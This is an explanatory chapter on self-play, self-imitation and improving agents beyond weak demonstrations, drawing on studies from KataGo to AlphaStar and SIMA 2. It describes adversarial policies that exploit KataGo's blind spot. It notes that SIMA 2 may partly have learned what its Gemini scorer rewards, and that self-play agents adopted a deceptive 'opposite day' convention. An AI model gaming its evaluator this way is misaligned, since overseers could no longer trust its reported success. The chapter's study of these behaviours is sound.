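In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent and always about equally strong, so the agent wins about half the time and has plenty to learn from. Many tasks have no opponent, though. A robot that has to open a drawer can't play against itself, and the difficulty of the task doesn't adjust to the robot's skill.

The agent can still be its own demonstrator by recording many attempts and copying the best ones. Filtering the Cornerstone club's games in this way raised the probability of a double threat only from 10% to 17%. The club's record was fixed, but an agent can play new games with the improved policy and filter again. In that example, players won 90% of games after a double threat and 50% after a quiet move, so each round multiplies the odds of a double threat by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If those winning rates stay the same, the probability after ten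 rounds is about 98%. As in expert iteration, the ceiling rises because each round has a better demonstrator, but here the improvement comes from selecting the best attempts instead of from search.

Self-imitation learning, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues proposed in 2018, does this one action at a time alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent stores its past actions with the return R that followed each one, and keeps an estimate V(s) of the return it expects from state s. The training penalty for a stored action is

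−log π(a|s) · max(R − V(s), 0).

This is the behaviour cloning penalty, weighted by how much better the attempt went than expected. If an agent in a maze expects a return of 0.1 and once finds the exit by chance, for a return of 1, it can repeatedly copy the actions on that path with a weight of about 0.9. Attempts that went worse than expected have a weight of zero. As the agent improves, V(s) rises and the weight on the old success shrinks towards zero.

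Like training only on won games, this rule can reward luck. If an agent that expects a draw tries a gamble that usually loses, each lucky win gets a weight of 1, while the losses and any safe drawing move get a weight of 0. The rule is safer where the same action always has the same result, because the agent can then get a high return again by repeating the actions that led to it.

An agent that learns only from itself also has a narrow range of experience. Ning, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Imitation Learning without Expert Demonstration*, argue that self-imitation often adds little because the agent has already learned from the same attempts. They instead train two agents that explore separately and copy each other. Each agent weights the other's actions by how far the return exceeded what it would have expected in that state, so an attempt that is routine for one agent may be very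 informative for the other. In one of their tasks, an agent earns nothing until it has found a key, unlocked a door and reached a goal, but if one agent happens to find the way, both can learn it.

On a simulated running robot, the agents that copied each other reached a reward of around 5,000, while ordinary reinforcement learning and self-imitation stayed below 2,000. Two agents collect twice as much experience per training round as one, which may explain part of the difference.

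Ye, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-evolved Imitation Learning in Simulated World*, apply the idea to robot arms without using reinforcement learning at all. Their method is not free of demonstrations, since it begins with between one and eight expert recordings of each task. A policy cloned from these attempts the task in a simulator, and the program keeps the successful attempts and adds some of them to the training data. Then the cycle repeats. On ten long tasks, success rose as follows:

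| Expert recordings per task | Clone | After self-imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 40.4% |
| 4 | 40.8% | 54.3% |
| 8 | 63.4% | 75.4% |

With two recordings and its own successes, the policy thus did about as well as a clone of four.

A policy that copies its successes could easily repeat the same few movements. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues shift the objects slightly before each attempt and also collect attempts from a second policy, whose parameters are a running average of the first one's. They then train a small network to classify attempts by task, and keep the ones it classifies with the least confidence. These differ most from the expert recordings and proved more useful than the most typical attempts or a random selection. Since every candidate has already succeeded, an unusual attempt is likely to show another way of doing the task rather than a mistake.

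The results also show that the method needs occasional success. A policy that succeeds in 4.6% of attempts has a 31% chance of failing 25 times in a row, which would leave it with nothing new to copy. Without recordings, a policy that moves the arm at random would probably never finish a long task. A beginner at Cornerstone avoids this problem by playing another beginner, because one of them must win unless they draw.

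## Where self-play fails: cycles, missed strategies and human conventions

Two beginners who play each other will nearly always produce a result to learn from, but beating a copy of oneself isn't always a sign of good play. Self-play assumes that it is, that a simulator can run games quickly, and that a program can score them.

Board games usually offer fast play and a clear score, while physical tasks often offer neither. At one minute per attempt, a robot would take about 310 years to match the 163 million games on which the Stratego program Ataraxos trained. It is harder to check whether a program that beats itself also plays well, because this can be false even in a game with simple rules and a clear winner.

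### Rock-paper-scissors and fictitious play

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest version. If that version always plays rock, the new one learns to play paper. The next learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, so comparing only neighbouring versions would suggest constant improvement, even though the fourth version is identical to the first.

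Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, avoids this by training each new version against all the earlier ones, weighted equally. After rock and paper, the best response is paper again. It beats rock and draws with paper, for an average of half a point, while scissors averages 0. The choices still cycle, in longer and longer runs, but the overall shares of rock, paper and scissors approach one third each. No opponent can gain an advantage over a player who picks at random in those proportions.

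Engineers approximate fictitious play by having the program play against a league, which is a pool of its past versions. OpenAI Five did this for some of its games. AlphaStar's league also included agents trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others.

### How large the pool has to be

Beginners at Cornerstone might form a cycle too. A rusher, who makes one direct threat per move, could beat a builder, who spends several moves preparing a double threat. The builder would beat a blocker, who can block only one square at a time. The blocker would beat the rusher by blocking each threat as it comes. All three might lose to any player with a month's practice.

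Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that most games people enjoy have the structure of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle because there are many styles of mediocre play, and narrow again towards the best play.

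In the simplest version of the model, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a layer beats everything in the layers below. Suppose the rusher, builder and blocker make up one layer, and the training pool contains all three. A new agent that beats the whole pool can't be one of the three, because none of them beats itself. It can't come from a lower layer either, so it must come from a higher one. If the pool contains only the blocker, the builder also beats the whole pool, and training can cycle among the three. To prevent this, the pool has to be at least as large as the layer. Training against only the latest version is safe in a game without cycles, where every layer has one strategy.

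Human games may also be useful under this model, because an agent that begins by imitating decent players starts higher up, where the layers are smaller, and so needs fewer opponents to keep improving.

The middle of the spinning top can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player fills one half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number, reads the opponent's number from the other half, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a table. Each half has 180 usable points, which allows 180! orders, more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Nobody plays Go like this, so we can infer little from the theorem about how often cycles disrupt real training.

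Their experiments covered nine games, including tic-tac-toe and Go on a three-by-three board. For each game, they sampled up to about 1,000 strategies, mostly tree-search programs of varied strength. They then simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a pool with the weakest program that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled, but pools above a critical size, which differed between games, almost always reached the strongest program.

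### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

If cycles fade near the top, a superhuman program should rarely lose to a weak player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. During its searches, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It practised first against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

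The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and the researchers blocked it with a simple rule. A second adversary exploited a deeper weakness. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and KataGo did not detect that the whole ring was about to be captured. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training this adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

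The adversary beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program, but loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. The three therefore form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Human experts have also learned the adversary's strategy and used it to beat several Go programs without a computer's help.

Wang and colleagues had reasoned that self-play would already have found any exploit that was easy to discover. It may have missed this one because both players were copies of KataGo. If both rate an endangered ring as safe, neither will try to capture it, so game results rarely correct the mistake. Random noise in the search encourages single odd moves, but the attack needs a long series of moves that KataGo rates as bad.

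The result is also a problem for the layered model, in which a strong strategy beats every weak one. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled programs that played ordinary games at various strengths. None had been trained to exploit one particular opponent, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a cycle of this kind.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three repairs. KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written ring positions. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker and a defender in turn. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of neural network was to blame. New attackers then had these win rates:

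| Defender | Defender's search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 512 continuations | 91% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games in the third row won only 4% when the same defender searched 4,096 continuations. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them.

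But the defenders learned to stop particular attacks, not the general pattern behind them. Most of the successful new attacks also captured a ring, with a different shape or different stones inside. A person who understands one version can deal with the others. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause and suggest training against a varied population of opponents. Self-play ratings won't reveal such weaknesses, but an engineer with a new Cornerstone program could at least look for them by training an attacker against a fixed copy of it.

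### Agents that cooperate only with their copies

Cornerstone and Go have two players and one winner, so a player who is ready for the opponent's best reply can only gain from a mistake. This isn't true when players share a score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that prepares for the worst expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent errs. In the cooperative game, an agent that expects its partner to play the best move chooses an option that could earn 8 points, and gets 1 when the partner plays something else.

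Self-play makes this worse by creating conventions, which are ways of playing that work only because the other players follow them too. Arkhangorodsky, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play*, trained a pair of programs to act as passenger and driver. The passenger's destination is one of two coffee shops. The passenger names a shop, and the driver chooses where to go based only on what the passenger said. Both lose 1 point for arriving at the wrong shop and earn 1 point for the right one, or 1.1 if the passenger also named it correctly.

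In 3 of 100 training runs with one algorithm and 16 of 100 with another, the pair settled on "opposite day", in which the passenger names the wrong shop and the driver goes to the other one. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because a passenger who told the truth, as a human would, would always end up at the wrong shop. Without the 0.1 bonus for honesty, the two conventions would score equally well.

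Carroll and colleagues studied less obvious conventions in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for 20 points. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually played as if traffic would flow in one direction for each part of the task. When people went the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way.

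The researchers then recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, cloned the players, and trained a reinforcement learning agent with the clone as its partner. In a study with 60 people, this agent scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. In some cases, the agent and its human partner outscored pairs of people. The clone's skill didn't cap the agent's, because the clone was a partner that only had to behave enough like a person.

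### Keeping self-play close to human play

Conventions also matter in competitive games with more than two players. In Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centres, and each depends on what the others tolerate or support. *No-press* Diplomacy forbids talking, so players communicate only through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned without human games and became superhuman at a two-player version.

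In the full game, an agent trained on human data lost by a wide margin when all its opponents were copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA did no better than average against agents trained on human data. DORA had found a stable way for seven players to play, but it was very different from how humans play.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy*, combine self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. If h is a clone of human players and Q(a) is the expected return of action a, the agent's policy π in a given state maximises

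Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ h),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is to make π(a) proportional to h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose action a 90% of the time and b 10%. If both actions are equally good, the agent keeps these proportions, so it follows the human convention when another would score no better. If b is worth one point more and λ is 0.25, the odds of b rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the agent plays b 86% of the time. It can therefore outplay the people it learned from while still making sense to them. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two agents trained this way ranked first and third by Elo rating.

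### Cooperation without human games

Another response to the problem is to train agents with the varied partners that self-play lacks, which needn't be human. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents for Overcooked from different random starting points and saved each at the beginning, middle and end of training. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96 versions. These partners had different conventions because of their different starting points, and the early versions had low skill.

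In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soup than teams with a self-play agent or with an agent trained alongside a human clone. People also preferred it as a partner. The unskilled versions were essential to its training. When paired with a clone of human players, the agent made 10.6 deliveries per game as a team, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had trained only with the finished versions. However, the comparison with the agent trained alongside a human clone put human data at a disadvantage, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of them to build that agent's training partner.

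Random starting points also can't supply every kind of human behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a kitchen in which tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Agents trained for points cook only onion soup, but a person may prefer tomato. An agent trained with 96 onion cooks is likely to spoil that person's soup by adding an onion. More self-play for the same score won't fix this, because the score, though clear, leaves out the person's preference.

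Later work deliberately made the partners more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which looks for conventions that work badly with those it has already found, then trains an agent that can handle them all. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and CoMeDi was the only method tested that scored higher with people.

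Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training in many kitchens might force agents to learn more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined this idea with varied partners. The researchers trained a small group of self-play agents in randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with early, middle and late versions of them. The new agent also had to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating the partner's moves.

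A test reported in November 2026 paired the agent with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than five other methods, four of which had trained in those kitchens, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. In a simpler game, agents that had trained with themselves in many environments still formed private conventions. When they met a new partner in a new environment, they scored about half as much as the agent with varied partners. None of the six methods in the human study used human games, so the study does not show whether such games would have helped.

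### How much human games are worth in Hanabi

A little human data can be enough to teach a program an existing language. In Lovering and Pavlick's *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (2020), programs learned to describe objects to each other. Programs trained only with each other communicated well but developed their own vocabulary. By combining self-play with tens of interactions with a speaker, a program could learn an existing vocabulary almost perfectly, but only if the interactions were high-quality.

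The card game Hanabi is a harder test. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints about which to play. A perfect score is 25, and three mistakes end the game with a score of 0. Programs playing with copies of themselves have averaged 24.61, partly by giving hints secret meanings. One pair used "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play.

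Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected about 147,000 games from a Hanabi website but released only 3,079, to encourage methods that need little human data. They used the full collection to build stand-ins for human players, by cloning and then by self-play with a penalty for departing from the clone. For two-player games, the self-play stage raised the stand-ins' average score with their own copies by 3 to 4 points, while their accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. Other agents then played with these stand-ins:

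| Training for two-player Hanabi | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a clone as partner | About 101,000 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Reinforcement learning with a clone as partner | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Self-play partners of varied skill | None | 14.01 |
| Cloning, then self-play with a penalty | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
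| Cloning | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning, the best method that uses no human games, prevents agents from developing secret meanings for their moves. During training, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if someone without conventions had made them, so a hint about red cards means only that those cards are red. Later rounds of training build more complex play on this basis. The varied partners that worked so well in Overcooked were much less useful here, even with 144 of them.

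Penalizing an agent for departing from human play also depends on having a good clone of that play. The method that produced the stand-ins from about 101,000 games was also tried with 1,858 games, and the resulting agent scored only 12.76, probably because the penalty kept it close to a clone that could barely play.

Explaining the conventions in words helped a language model that had no special training in Hanabi. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored an average of 5.43 without an explanation and 9.91 with one, across 100 games. Much stronger language models have appeared since.

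The stand-ins are programs, and Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet checked the ranking with people. The top agent may also have benefited because it learned from the same games as the stand-ins. With these partners, a good algorithm that used no human data did better than training on 1,858 recorded games but worse than training on 101,000.

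## Starting from weak demonstrations and improving by reinforcement

In Hanabi, a clone that could barely play was still a useful training partner for a better agent. An agent can also start its training from a weak clone, which matters most in tasks where an untrained agent almost never succeeds.

### What a poor clone is worth at the cold start

Suppose a task has ten choices with four options each, and an attempt earns a reward only if all ten are correct. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. It is stuck at the cold start, the stage when an agent plays too badly to earn any reward it could learn from.

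Now suppose the agent starts as a clone of mediocre players and makes each choice correctly 70% of the time. It succeeds with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about once in 35 attempts. In 10,000 attempts the clone would earn about 280 rewards, while the random agent would have a 1% chance of earning even one. A clone that is right only 40% of the time would still succeed about 110 times as often as random play.

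The demonstrations only have to be right often enough for the agent to earn some rewards, because reinforcement learning can then raise it above its demonstrators. For example, if a task takes ten independent choices that must all be right, improving the accuracy of each choice from 70% to 95% raises the success rate from about 3% to 60%.

The clone's mistakes must vary from one attempt to the next. If the demonstrators always get the fourth choice wrong, a perfect clone of them will never succeed, even if it gets the other nine right. The clone should also sample its moves during practice. Always playing the most probable move can make it stronger, but if that move is wrong at even one of the ten choices, every attempt will fail.

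### Training the clone further

The simplest way to combine imitation and reinforcement learning is to start reinforcement learning from the clone's parameters and stop using the recordings. Further training then depends only on the reward, so the limit set by the demonstrators' skill can eventually disappear.

The agent may lose the clone's skill before improving on it. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to a medium level, then continued training with a new, untrained value network. Performance fell, for the same reason as with Pezzotti's Blood Bowl agent. Pretraining the value network on the demonstrations only partly helps, because the network needs examples of bad play as well as good play.

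### Keeping the demonstrations in memory

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced DQfD, a method that uses the recordings throughout training. It builds on DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and learns from a memory of the agent's past play. DQfD stores the demonstrations in this memory permanently, so new experience can overwrite only the agent's own older experience. It also gives them a bonus that makes the program draw them more often.

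Before the agent plays at all, it trains on the demonstrations with four penalties. Two of them compare its value estimates with what happened one step and ten steps later, and another discourages large parameters. The remaining one pushes the demonstrator's action, a_E, above the alternatives:

max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E), with the maximum taken over all actions a.

The margin m(a) is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for every other action. If the demonstrator's action has an estimated value of 2.0 and the best alternative has 1.5, the penalty is 1.5 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 0.3. The penalty is zero when the demonstrator's action is valued at least 0.8 above the best alternative. Without this penalty, the network would learn from its own unfounded estimates for actions that nobody took, which is also a problem in offline reinforcement learning.

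Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using three to twelve recorded human playthroughs of each. Plain imitation did worse than the demonstrator in every game, but DQfD beat the best recorded playthrough in 14. During the first million steps, it outscored a similar algorithm without demonstrations in 41 games, and that algorithm needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Filling the memory with demonstrations at the start and letting new experience overwrite them worked less well in the two games where the researchers tried it.

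The demonstrators still partly limit DQfD. The margin penalty keeps applying in the recorded states, so it pushes the agent towards the demonstrator's choice even after the agent has found a better one. This push isn't always strong enough to matter. In Road Runner, where agents usually find a scoring trick that people don't use, DQfD eventually matched the algorithm trained without demonstrations. By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 had passed a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set without demonstrations, though it needed far more play.

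### A penalty for departing from the clone

An engineer can also discard the recordings but keep the clone, h, and penalise the agent for playing differently. The agent then maximises

E[R(τ)] − λ E[Σ KL(π(·|s) ‖ h(·|s))],

where the sum runs over the states in a trajectory and λ sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI's Minecraft agent and the human-like Diplomacy agents trained with penalties of this kind.

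For a single decision, the solution is the one from Diplomacy, in which π(a) is proportional to h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). Take the Cornerstone position in which the clone plays a double threat 10% of the time and a quiet move 90%. The double threat wins 90% of games and the quiet move half, so their expected returns are 0.8 and 0. In another position, the clone plays a terrible blunder 1% of the time, and the agent's early value estimates wrongly put the blunder 0.8 above everything else. The policy that maximises the objective would then play these moves with the following probabilities:

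| λ | Double threat | Blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 36% |
| 0.05 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A large λ protects the agent from bad estimates but also keeps it from improving much, while a small λ lets it act on good and bad estimates alike. It therefore makes sense to start with a strong penalty and weaken it as the estimates improve, so that the demonstrators' skill limits the agent less over time.

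With a fixed λ, the limit persists. For the agent to play a move half the time, the move's advantage over the alternatives must be λ · ln((1 − h)/h), where h is the clone's probability of playing it. If the clone plays a move one time in a million and λ is 0.2, the required advantage is about 2.8. But the difference between a certain win and a certain loss is only 2, so the agent will hardly ever play that move, even if every other move loses.

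Weakening the constraint doesn't always undo its early effects. In *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations*, Pshikhachev, Egorov and Ivanov (2022) tested a method that gradually relaxes a limit on how far the agent may depart from its demonstrators. The agent had to cross a grid to reach a distant reward, and the recordings mixed one perfect crossing with up to 99 that went the wrong way. In the two hardest versions, the method succeeded only occasionally. The researchers suggest that the agent first learned to go the wrong way and had no other experience by the time the constraint was loose.

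### Letting the clone play the opening

In Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, which Uchendu and colleagues propose, the clone, called the guide, plays the first part of each attempt, and a separate policy plays the rest and learns from the result. This learner doesn't have to resemble the clone. At first the guide plays nearly to the end. Whenever the pair performs well enough, the learner takes over earlier, until it plays the whole task alone.

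In the task with ten choices, the guide would make the first nine and the learner would guess the last, so they would succeed with probability 0.7⁹ × 0.25, or about once in 99 attempts. Once the learner has mastered the last choice, it also takes over the ninth, and the pair succeeds about once in 69 attempts while the learner is still guessing there. By the final stage, the learner knows every choice except the first, so a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time. The first stage is the hardest, but success there is still about 10,000 times as likely as with random play.

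Uchendu and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick a particular object from a table. They compared it with cloning and with the same reinforcement learning algorithm when it only had the demonstrations in its memory:

| Demonstrations | Clone | Demonstrations in memory | Jump-Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 29% | 54% |
| 200 | 16% | 44% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 15% | 52% |
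| 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 55% |

A guide that succeeded in 5% of attempts was almost as useful as one that succeeded in 48%. Handing over at a random point in each attempt, rather than in ordered stages, slowed learning at first but led to about the same final performance.

The demonstrators' skill eventually stops limiting the learner, because the guide ends up making no choices. But the guide has to reach useful places. In the largest of several simulated mazes, policies trained on 10,000 recorded steps were such poor guides that the method scored about 0.1 out of 100. A guide that stood still would be worse than none, because the learner would waste time waiting to take control.

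The accompanying theory has the same condition. With simple methods that explore by trying actions at random, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With a guide that visits the states along the best route often enough, it grows only polynomially, even if the guide chooses badly once it gets there. But a weak guide reaches the later states less often as the task gets longer. The 70% clone reaches the last of ten choices without a mistake about once in 25 attempts, and the last of 20 only about once in 880. With a guide like this, the required number of attempts still grows exponentially, though much more slowly than with random play.

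### AlphaStar's use of human games

DeepMind's AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, started from a clone of human play and was penalised for departing from it. A match lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of decisions, each with around 10²⁶ possible actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of learning by trial and error alone with an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so it will learn to avoid them before it learns to fly them well.

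The researchers first trained clones on 971,000 replays from human players rated above 3,500 on the game's own Elo-like scale, the top 22%. They then trained the clones further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. In one match-up, this raised the win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96%. DeepMind (2019) put that bot at around the level of a human gold player, in the lower half of the game's seven leagues.

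The clones played anonymously on the public server and averaged a rating of 3,699, above 84% of players. That was only about 200 points above the weakest players in the replays and 2,500 below the players whose wins they were last trained on, so the imitation gap was large.

Each agent then trained by reinforcement learning on wins and losses. It paid a constant penalty for departing from the clone, and in some games it also earned rewards for following a strategy taken from a human replay, such as a particular order of buildings. To avoid the cycles of ordinary self-play, the agents trained in a league of 12 with different roles:

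- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races (factions), played about a third of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past members of the league.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that beat everyone in the league.

The main agents chose past opponents with a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p is a positive constant. With p = 2, an opponent the agent beats 20% of the time comes up 64 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Saved copies of all 12 agents joined the league, which had almost 900 members after 44 days. The exploiters periodically restarted from the original clone, which brought human strategies back into the league.

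AlphaStar's final agents reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races, which put them above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the top league. They played with limits on speed and a restricted view of the map, much as people do. Reinforcement learning had raised the clones' ratings by more than 2,000 points. But the last set of replays came from players rated above 6,200, so the results don't show that AlphaStar surpassed its best demonstrators.

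To measure the value of human data, the researchers repeated parts of the training on one map with one race. Ratings in this test start at 0 for a bot that never acts, and the game's Very Easy bot has 418:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Clone without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty | 1,400 |
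| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning alone improved the clone by only 84 points. Adding a fixed penalty for departing from human play improved it by another 380, probably because the penalty preserved a variety of strategies that the agent would otherwise have abandoned before learning to use them. In principle, though, a fixed penalty limits how far an agent can improve.

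The experiment is weaker evidence about what an agent could do without human games if it trained for longer. Each of these runs lasted ten billion steps, and the agent with no human data earned rewards only for winning. OpenAI Five needed no demonstrations for Dota 2, but it trained for far longer and also earned rewards for intermediate successes.

### Methods that replace their teacher

AlphaStar's penalty always referred to the same clone of human play. An alternative is to replace the demonstrations as the agent improves.

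Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations*, do this with a method called self-adaptive imitation learning. It has one memory for the teacher's play and another for the agent's. A network learns to tell the two apart, and the agent earns a reward of about

log(d_T/d_B + 1),

where d_T and d_B measure how common an action in a given state is in the teacher's memory and in the agent's. An action three times as common in the teacher's memory earns 1.39, and one that is equally common in both earns 0.69. The agent therefore tries things that the teacher did more often than its own earlier versions.

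Whenever the agent completes an attempt that scores higher than the worst one in the teacher's memory, the program adds it to that memory, so the agent has better attempts to imitate as it improves. The program also trains the agent directly on examples from the teacher's memory. These make up half of each batch at first, and their share falls to zero once the agent starts to match the teacher.

On four simulated movement tasks that gave a score only at the end, agents surpassed a mediocre teacher after seeing one recording. When the researchers stopped adding the agents' attempts to the teacher's memory, performance levelled off at about that of the teacher. This supports the argument that fixed demonstrations limit how skilled an agent can become, since the only change was whether the demonstrations could improve.

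Pshikhachev and colleagues get a similar effect from self-imitation learning, in which an agent copies its own attempts that went better than predicted. They put the demonstrations in the agent's memory and treat them like its own experience. A demonstration stops affecting training once the agent's predicted return is as high as the demonstration's, so nobody has to decide in advance when to weaken its influence.

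They gave their agents 25 recordings by weak demonstrators on each of four control tasks:

| Task | Demonstrator | Clone | Self-imitation from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 11 | 6 | 393 |
| Walker | 288 | 310 | 502 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 4 | 36 |
| Cartpole | 63 | 2 | 674 |

Self-imitation without demonstrations scored almost nothing on three of the tasks and 71 on Walker. The demonstrations were therefore essential, even where they were very poor. In all four tasks, the program stopped using them soon after the agent began to outperform the demonstrator.

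The method ignores useful play that earns no reward. If a robot must stack three cubes and a recording shows someone stacking only two, the recording has a return of zero and the agent learns nothing from it. DQfD would still train the agent to copy those actions because its margin penalty doesn't depend on the return.

Both methods start from recordings that include the demonstrator's actions. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) requires only the sequence of states. As the agent explores, it learns how its own actions change the state and uses this to infer what the demonstrator did. A confidence estimate determines whether the agent learns from the demonstrator or from its own experience, so the demonstrator's influence can fade once it stops helping. In the best case, the agent's return was 130% higher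 than that of DQN without demonstrations.

A second version handles demonstrators whose abilities differ from the agent's. Suppose the demonstrator moves only horizontally and vertically on a grid, while the agent moves only diagonally. The agent can't copy any of the demonstrator's steps, but if the demonstrator moves two cells to the right, the agent can reach the same cell by going up and right, then down and right. This version looks for states that both can reach, and it learned up to 64% faster than the methods it was compared with.

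### SIMA 2 and tasks without a score

All these methods need a reward from the environment, but many video games and nearly all household tasks don't provide one for an instruction such as "go to the campfire". *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that follows such instructions in 3D games, using only the picture on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse.

The researchers started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model that completed only 3.2% of the tasks before it was trained on gameplay. The larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, though much stronger general models have appeared since. They trained Flash-Lite mainly on recordings of paid players, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check, for example by reading text on the screen. The resulting agent performed close to human level in the games it had trained on.

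The researchers next put the agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never played, and gave it no human demonstrations there. A separate Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The agent trained on its own scored attempts and tried again. At first it succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds it succeeded on all of them. Its average score passed that of people who had played for several hours.

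The same model scored both the training attempts and the final ones, so the agent may partly have learned what that model scores highly. A separate test gives better evidence of progress. Another Gemini model chose the practice tasks, and the agent learned to use ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. It then got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, though a person still told it what to do at each stage.

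After practising in city scenes generated by a model called Genie 3, the agent also did better on most of the tasks in natural scenes that it hadn't practised. It still had trouble with long tasks and could remember only a short stretch of its recent play.

### Skild's robot soccer

On September 23, 2026, the robotics company Skild AI announced a robot that had learned soccer through self-play. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) argues that models like its S1 "are capped at human capability" because they train first on human data, and that self-play can take robots far beyond this. According to the company, the soccer model played 140 years of simulated soccer against recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. It learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle. The company then transferred it to a humanoid robot that played a real match.

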